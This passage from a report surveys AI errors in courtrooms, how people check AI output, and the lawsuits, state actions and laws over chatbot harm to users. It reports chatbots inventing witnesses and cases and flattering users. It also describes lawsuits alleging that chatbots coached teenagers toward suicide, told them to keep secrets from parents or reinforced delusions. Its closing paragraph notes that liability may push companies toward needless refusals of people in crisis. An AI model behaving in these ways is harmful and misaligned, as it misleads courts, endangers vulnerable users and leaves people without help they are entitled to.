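In New Mexico, a lawyer named Stephen Aarons appealed against a client's murder conviction, using a brief that he had prepared with ChatGPT. The state's supreme court held him in contempt in September 2026 and fined him $5,000, as Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) summarises the court's order. The brief included testimony from four witnesses who didn't exist, one of them a police officer named Michelle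 Amarillo. It also attributed false testimony to other people and misrepresented two real decisions.

Aarons told the justices that he had not compared the brief with the trial transcript, according to *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026). He said he had assumed that ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof summary of proceedings". The court threw out all the briefs in the appeal and appointed a public defender, so his client had to start the written arguments again.

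Tom Applewhite, a lawyer in Illinois, left himself almost no time to check an AI tool's answers during a hearing in an employment case in November 2026. He typed the judge's questions into the tool on his phone and read out the replies. *美国一律师庭审几乎全靠AI，气坏法官* (伊文, 2026) reports that he sometimes paused for 20 to 30 seconds. The judge, Nancy Rosenstengel, told him to argue the case himself, but he carried on. She wrote in her order that there was "no sign" that he assessed whether the answers were accurate or served his client (quoted in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*, Wilkins, 2026).

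Rosenstengel did not punish Applewhite, but she banned lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI while presenting arguments or during a trial. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that Applewhite told Reuters he had used AI responsibly. 伊文 reports that he defended the tool as a closed system that drew on ten years of case records and wasn't connected to the internet. That may make invented cases less likely, but Applewhite still hadn't properly judged whether each argument helped his client, and a lawyer can't do much of that while reading an answer aloud for the first time.

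Such errors reach British courts too. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a statement that would secure the highest sentence and make the reader cry. Checking the statement against the transcript would reveal any invented details, but might not reveal a biased selection of true ones.

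### What the count of court cases means

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about false AI-generated material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November and would reach about 200 at the same pace.

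Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the fall. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The fall is good news, but it may owe little to better checking, because the count will drop if models invent fewer cases, even if lawyers check no more carefully. The latest figure may also rise as more decisions are found.

The database also can't show how often people miss an error. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it generally includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out false material that nobody noticed and errors that a lawyer corrected before filing. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people without lawyers. Many of these people have no legal training to help them check an answer.

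### Approving messages of support

Someone who reviews a message of emotional support has no transcript or law report to compare it with. At Koko, a nonprofit service on which volunteers write to people in distress, OpenAI's GPT-3 drafted replies and volunteers decided whether to send them. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced in January 2023 that the service had supported about 4,000 people this way, with about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the supervised messages higher than those that volunteers wrote alone, and response times halved to under a minute.

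Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy feels empty. The announcement drew heavy criticism from people who doubted the recipients had properly agreed to take part.

The volunteers could reject a draft and presumably wanted to help, but they knew only what a stranger had typed. They could therefore judge whether a draft sounded kind much better than whether it suited the person. Nobody independently assessed how much danger the person was in. High ratings can't replace that assessment, since people also rate sycophantic answers highly. Morris's figures also don't include how often the volunteers changed or rejected a draft, which would have been the best evidence of whether they were supervising GPT-3 or just sending its messages faster.

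### Comparing the remedies

The most obvious remedy is to check each source, which works well but only for some kinds of error. Wingate now has his staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools for comparing AI's legal work with real court records.

| Error | What would catch it | Where it happened or could happen |
|---|---|---|
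| An invented case | Looking the case up | The Avianca brief |
| An invented quotation | Searching the text of the case | Neals's ruling |
| A real decision misdescribed | Reading the decision | The New Mexico brief |
| Invented testimony | Comparing it with the transcript | The New Mexico brief |
| Evidence left out | Reading the record without the AI's summary | A judge's summary of a long case |
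| An argument that hurts the client | Knowing the case and what the client wants | The Illinois hearing |

Court rules tend to cover the top rows of this table. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule that requires filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could comply fully and still file a brief with invented witnesses, because witnesses aren't legal authorities.

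Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer can catch a wider range of errors. Suppose a doctor and a model each get 20% of diagnoses wrong, independently of each other. The model is wrong and the doctor right in

0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of cases,

so the doctor's own diagnosis conflicts with four fifths of the model's errors. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people overruled only about a fifth of the faulty answers. The method costs more time, because the doctor has to make every diagnosis from scratch. In another 16% of cases the doctor is the one who is wrong, so someone has to look again at about a third of all cases.

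However, forming a view before consulting the chatbot isn't enough on its own. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, all the participants had committed to an answer before the chatbot argued with them, and many still changed it. A reviewer should therefore write down their first view and settle any disagreement by checking the sources rather than debating the chatbot.

One court has recognised the value of forming an opinion before consulting a chatbot. A defendant in a lawsuit over an axe tried to exclude an expert who had asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head to its handle. The expert had already finished his report when he asked, and Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* reports that the court saw "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired his judgement. That seems right, but ChatGPT's agreement adds little support for his opinion,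 particularly if he revealed that opinion in his question.

A second reader helps to the extent that the two readers miss different errors. If each catches 20% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If the second reader relaxes because a colleague has already approved the draft, the second reading could add almost nothing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review a draft independently before it reaches him. The medical results support this remedy, but nobody seems to have tested it on court rulings.

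Feedback has the best experimental support, and courts and companies could use it much more. An employer could add known errors to the work that reviewers check and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. This would give reviewers a reason to look for errors and help the employer estimate how many real ones they miss.

When there is too much material to check, people can review a random sample. In a lawsuit that DLA Piper (2026) describes, LinkedIn used AI to decide which documents it had to hand over, and people reviewed samples from each category. The other side did not object to the use of AI, and the court rejected its complaints about other parts of the method. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling shows whether a tool is good enough to use, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected, which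 may be tolerable when sorting emails but not when sentencing people.

The evidence for training is weaker. JudgeGPT's lectures changed what judges asked the chatbot to do, but the trial did not measure whether they caught more errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. A course of that length can teach lawyers that chatbots invent cases, but most must know that by now. One of the New Mexico justices told Aarons that the problem was in the news every day. Training would probably do more if it made people practise finding errors.

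Explanations from the AI may also help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found some benefit. The benefit probably depends on whether reading the explanation is easier than redoing the task, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer could increase overreliance.

The value of disclosure depends on who receives it, because someone still has to do the checking. Customers who learned that a bank's chatbot had an interest in their choice followed its advice just as often as those who weren't told. Disclosure is much more useful to an opposing lawyer, who has the knowledge, the time and a strong reason to check. Opposing lawyers found the errors in both Judge Neals's and Judge Wingate's rulings without any disclosure, but they might have found them sooner if they had been told that AI had been used.

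Bans work when someone can see people break them. Rosenstengel can easily see a lawyer typing on a phone in front of her, although her ban can't stop the lawyer from memorising a chatbot's argument the night before. Neals already had a ban, and the intern broke it without anyone noticing. He has since put it in writing, which makes it clearer but no easier to enforce. He acknowledges that even his citation checker contains AI. Other judges and law professors argue in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that courts would gain more by embracing the technology. They have a point, since a ban also gives staff a reason to hide their use of AI, and a judge who doesn't know that a draft came from a chatbot won't look for a chatbot's mistakes.

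### Compared with people working alone

People made plenty of mistakes before they had chatbots. Judges overlooked evidence and lawyers misdescribed cases, so the fair comparison is with the same person working alone, not with a perfect reviewer. AI often does well in that comparison. If the 25-point gain and 15-point loss in Shaw and Nave's first experiment stayed the same for an assistant that is right a share *a* of the time, the average change would be

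25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) points,

which is positive whenever *a* is above 37.5%. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would raise accuracy by 23 points, even with users who rarely question it.

This is a strong argument for letting people use accurate chatbots, but it doesn't show that people check their answers well. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and its users overrule a fifth of the errors, about 4% of the answers are still wrong. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the chatbot's accuracy, so a company that releases a less accurate model can't count on its users to catch the extra errors.

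Chatbots also make errors that people aren't used to looking for. A tired lawyer may misremember what a witness said, but is very unlikely to invent four named witnesses. Careless human work often has typos and gaps that a supervisor can learn to spot, but a chatbot's invented testimony has neither and reads as smoothly as real testimony.

For some tasks, the AI alone will be more accurate than the AI with a person who can overrule it, so requiring a person's approval would make the results worse on average. Approval can still be worth requiring for other reasons, such as making someone accountable for the decision, but a signature from someone who hasn't read the document is a poor way to do that.

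## Deciding who is answerable and what the law requires

When a lawyer files a brief containing a chatbot's mistakes, the court can punish the lawyer who signed it. No lawyer or judge stands between a teenager and a chatbot, so after a death the family usually sues the chatbot's company. No court is known to have found a chatbot's developer liable for a user's death or psychological harm, and the rulings on deaths have only decided which claims can go ahead. Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong answer about a refund, but that case involved a few hundred dollars and no injury.

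### Whether a chatbot is a product

In most US states, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if the company was careful. This rule, known as strict liability, generally doesn't cover services. When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, the company therefore argued that its app was a service. In her *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for those about the ideas it expressed.

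The design claims concerned missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that stuttered and appeared to type like a person. Conway drew on an earlier Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product. In that case, someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any ideas expressed in it.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He thinks only physical goods should count as products. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

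Conway's line between design and ideas is clear in some cases. An age check is part of the design, and a fictional queen's opinion is an idea. Sycophancy is harder to place because it appears only in the chatbot's words. But it comes from training, affects conversations on every subject, and can be reduced without choosing which opinions the chatbot expresses, so it seems more reasonable to treat it as a design feature. If a court disagreed, families could still sue for negligence, which also applies to services, but they would have to prove that the company had not taken reasonable care.

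The EU's new product liability directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Companies further up the supply chain may also be answerable. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google, which had allegedly contributed technology to Character.AI and supplied cloud services suited to its needs. Google had earlier refused to release a chatbot that Character.AI's founders built while working there, citing its safety policies. Goldman fears that the ruling could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for what others build with it. His fear has some basis, since the maker of a defective part can be liable in Florida if the defect causes an injury, but companies that make brakes for other companies' cars already operate under that rule.

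### Whether its words are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits both the government's power to restrict speech and the damages that courts can award for speech. Character.AI argued that its users have a right to receive its chatbots' words. In its motion, as AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains, the company cited a long line of cases in which courts dismissed claims against media and technology companies, including claims over a minor's suicide.

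Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but found that it had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. She considered whether a person had made an expressive choice, drawing on a Supreme Court justice's doubts about using AI to moderate social media. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it isn't, and more evidence could have changed her view.

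According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect predicted text, and wouldn't protect output this harmful even if it were speech. Goldman replies that strings of words are speech by definition. The free-speech group FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults for decades. The digital rights group EFF points out that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

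EFF's point is a strong reason to protect chatbots' output from censorship, but it doesn't show that companies should be immune from lawsuits. People can already be held liable for careless false statements, even though these are speech. The media precedents also involved games and films that weren't written for one person in danger, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for a particular user, who may have just disclosed a suicide plan. A court could protect a chatbot's political statements and still hold its developer responsible for how it answers a suicidal user.

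The higher courts have not resolved the matter. National Law Review reports that Conway refused to let the company appeal early, and the parties later settled. The same article says AI companies will probably also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because the company's own model writes the replies.

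### Whether the design or the warning was at fault

A family suing in California can show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The families suing OpenAI there say ChatGPT caused harm by remembering intimate details, acting like a human, flattering users, encouraging them to keep talking and always being available.

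Most of these features also help people. A chatbot that remembers a user's diagnosis can give better advice, and one that is always available can help when nobody else is awake. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a jury should count those benefits. Flattery is much harder to defend, because it gives users little that an accurate, kind answer wouldn't.

The defect may also be hard to identify. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. A plaintiff can't point to a faulty line of code but can compare how often two versions give dangerous replies to the same messages, just as an engineer can show that one tyre bursts more often than another without explaining every burst.

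Courts differ on whether plaintiffs can use a company's later safety measures to prove that the earlier product was defective. Federal courts generally don't allow it, because it could discourage companies from making repairs. California's courts allow it in strict liability cases. An update that made ChatGPT safer could therefore help a family in a state court in San Francisco but be inadmissible for the same purpose in a federal court nearby. A jury that heard about the update would still have to decide whether OpenAI could have made it in time.

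Garcia also alleged that Character.AI failed to warn parents, and that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway let this claim proceed. Under Florida law, such a claim fails if the person didn't read the existing warnings or already knew the risk, but Garcia did not have to show that she usually obeyed warnings. Goldman asks how a warning would have reached her when it was her son who used the app. A notice on his screen probably wouldn't have reached her, but a message to a parent's account might have.

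### Whether the chatbot caused the death, and what the user did

In Florida, a company isn't liable for a suicide unless it had a legal duty to the person who died. Conway found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged such a duty, because Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk by releasing its app and could control that risk. The duty is less clear when a user harms someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University planned, and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument would be weaker if OpenAI's software had flagged his messages.

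Even if the company owed the user a duty of care, the family generally has to prove that the company's fault more likely than not caused the death. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anything that came before. The families' best reply is that a safeguard against suicide exists to prevent that act, so a company can't use the act to excuse the lack of a safeguard. The companies' best argument is that many users were in danger before they opened the chat. A jury could accept both arguments and still have to decide whether better chatbot responses would have saved that person.

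In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, because the terms of use forbid using it for self-harm and require anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent. This argument is weak if a company knows that teenagers routinely ignore the terms. It is stronger if a user repeatedly disguised his intentions, though a jury would judge a 16-year-old by what is reasonable for someone his age.

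The amount at stake can depend heavily on the state. Suppose a jury puts a family's loss at $10 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the user. In California, the family would receive

$10 million × (1 − 0.60) = $4 million.

In Florida, it would usually receive nothing, because state law bars most claims by anyone more than half at fault.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue, including negligence and deceptive practices, but dismissed her claim that the company had intentionally caused her emotional distress. At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling contains no finding about why Sewell died.

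Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or, for good cause, reopen the case. A joint statement quoted by ABC17 News praised Character.AI for "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. This praise is weak evidence about the app because parties often negotiate such statements, and the settlement is not good evidence of guilt either.

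The largest group of cases is in California. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy brought together 12 lawsuits against OpenAI from across the state so that one judge can manage the shared evidence and legal questions. OpenAI supported the plan, while the Raine family and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge took over. Coordination can save families the cost of fighting separately for the same documents, but it can also delay whoever was closest to a trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the five people whose deaths featured in the original petition, who were aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

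No verdict is known in any of these cases. In November 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss that case or pause it while the state cases proceed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found that the state cases would not resolve every claim, partly because the alleged harms differ. His ruling concerned which court should hear the claims and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

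Newer lawsuits involve other products and kinds of advice. A North Carolina couple allege that their 13-year-old daughter used Google's Gemini on a school-issued Chromebook and that it coached her in planning suicide (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). If the allegation is true, the school's choice of software may matter as well as Google's design. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to reduce her seizure medication. They say this was practising medicine without a licence, much as Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practised law without one. Cause may be easier to establish in the epilepsy case, because doctors know a lot about what happens when patients stop taking such drugs.

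### States that sue for consumers

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how thoroughly it tests ChatGPT. They also allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it.

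A state that sues over a misleading safety claim generally doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. By contrast, Garcia's deceptive practices claim survived only because she alleged that Sewell himself believed the characters were real. The states still have to show that OpenAI's statements to customers were misleading or its practices were unfair, and a sincere statement that it was improving its safeguards might be neither.

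OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them. Its spokesman told reporters that the company wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI launched its version for teenagers. That timing wouldn't excuse any earlier deception, but it could affect which changes a court orders now. Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they do.

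States have also sued Character.AI. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accuses it of marketing a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. No court has ruled on whether the states' allegations are true. The lawsuits may change how companies behave even without a ruling, since Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle similar claims about social media.

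### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Winning a lawsuit is worth little if the company can't pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, which it blamed on high development costs (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. People with unresolved claims have to seek a share of what it has left, though its insurers may also pay.

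According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer could then usually run the same service without paying for harm that it did under the old owner. In early December, the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. If $32 million were all the money available for $50 million of debt, creditors would receive on average

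32 ÷ 50 = 64 cents per dollar.

Selling other assets could raise that figure, but legal fees would lower it. Lenders with a claim on specific assets get paid first, so a family with an injury claim could receive far less than the average.

Families may still be able to pursue claims against Google or the founders, which makes Conway's ruling on suppliers more important. States can generally still seek orders that protect the public, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. Requiring companion apps by law to carry insurance would help future claimants more than a new right to sue a company with no money.

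The sale also affects evidence. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that a group of states asked the court to deal with privacy and the protection of minors before any sale of data. Character.AI says it won't transfer the accounts or data of under-18s to the buyer. That protects children's privacy, but families may need those chats in court, so someone has to preserve them.

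### What the statutes require

Legislators have passed the first laws while the lawsuits are still pending. These laws address different risks and give different people the power to enforce them.

| Law | Main requirements | In force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if users could be misled, and operators must have a published plan for handling suicidal users. Known minors get a break reminder every three hours and protection from sexual content. | January 2026; annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
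| New York's companion law | Operators must detect signs of suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis services. They must tell users that the companion isn't human at the start and at least every three hours. | November 2025 | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Illinois's therapy law | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy. They may use AI for administration and support, but not to conduct therapy or make treatment decisions on its own. | August 2025 | The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation |
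| EU AI Act, manipulation | Bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm, or that exploits their age, disability or poverty | February 2025 | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

California and New York laws define companion chatbots broadly enough that the definitions may include a general chatbot people use for company. But the time-based reminders these laws require would rarely appear, because OpenAI's figures suggest that very few teenagers use ChatGPT long enough without a break to trigger them.

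The EU's ban applies if a system has the effect of distorting someone's behaviour, even if nobody intended the resulting harm, but the techniques must be subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative. It is unclear whether flattery that a model picked up in training counts as purposeful, and researchers have the same difficulty when they try to define manipulation. The ban also requires significant harm, which would exclude most sponsored book recommendations.

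The EU AI Act classifies tools as high-risk if they help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. It treats arbitration tools similarly if they affect the parties' rights. Developers of such tools must manage risks, keep records and allow effective human supervision, and the act mentions automation bias. Software that only anonymises rulings or handles office work is exempt. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk, but a court that adopts one for deciding cases may take on the developer's duties. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

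US senators introduced two bills on this in 2025. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks, and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they aren't human. The AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products and let people sue over defects in federal court, which would largely settle the question that divided Conway and Goldman. Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

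### What each approach would have changed

Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI burdens users very little, but it probably wouldn't have changed much in the known cases. Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters' words were made up, and Garcia alleges that Sewell believed in them anyway. Soelberg knew he was talking to ChatGPT. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery affected people just as much when they believed an AI had written it. Disclosure would help more with unlicensed "therapists", since their claimed credentials may lead people to follow their advice.

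An age limit with a working age check would have kept Sewell off Character.AI, which app stores rated suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024. A ban covering only companion chatbots might not have helped Adam Raine, who started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. No age limit would have helped Soelberg or the three adults among the five people whose deaths are described in the California petition. Young people who benefit from chatbots would also lose the most from age limits. In McBain and colleagues' survey, nearly all the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice when upset found it helpful, and some may have had nobody else to ask.

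Design duties could cover users of any age, but their effect depends on what they require. California and New York both require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. But Adam's parents object to what ChatGPT told him alongside its referrals, so ChatGPT could have complied with a rule that requires only referrals. A duty to respond safely throughout a long conversation would address their allegations much better. Soelberg's public chats contain no discussion of suicide, so his case would need a different duty, which is to avoid reinforcing delusions.

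A design rule can also block good treatment, as in Illinois. A chatbot like Therabot, which performed well in a supervised trial, would probably be unlawful there if it conducted therapy itself. A general chatbot that never claims to offer therapy can stay available, although the evidence that it helps is weaker. An exception for tools that have passed clinical trials would mostly solve this problem.

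Liability can cover harms that no legislator foresaw, such as harm from a schedule for stopping epilepsy medication. But it is slow, and nearly three years after Sewell's death, no court has decided what caused it. Lawsuits can still influence a company before a verdict. A year after Garcia sued, and before California's law took effect, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors, although her lawsuit was not the only pressure on the company.

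Under liability law, a company may have to pay for a death its chatbot contributed to, but it earns nothing for the Replika users who said the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. If a chatbot refuses to discuss suicide and the user then dies, the family will find it much harder to prove that the chatbot was to blame than if it had given a dangerous answer. The safest policy for the company may therefore be to turn away people in crisis. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by giving some legal protection to companies that pass independent tests of long conversations, provided the tests penalise needless refusals as well as dangerous answers.
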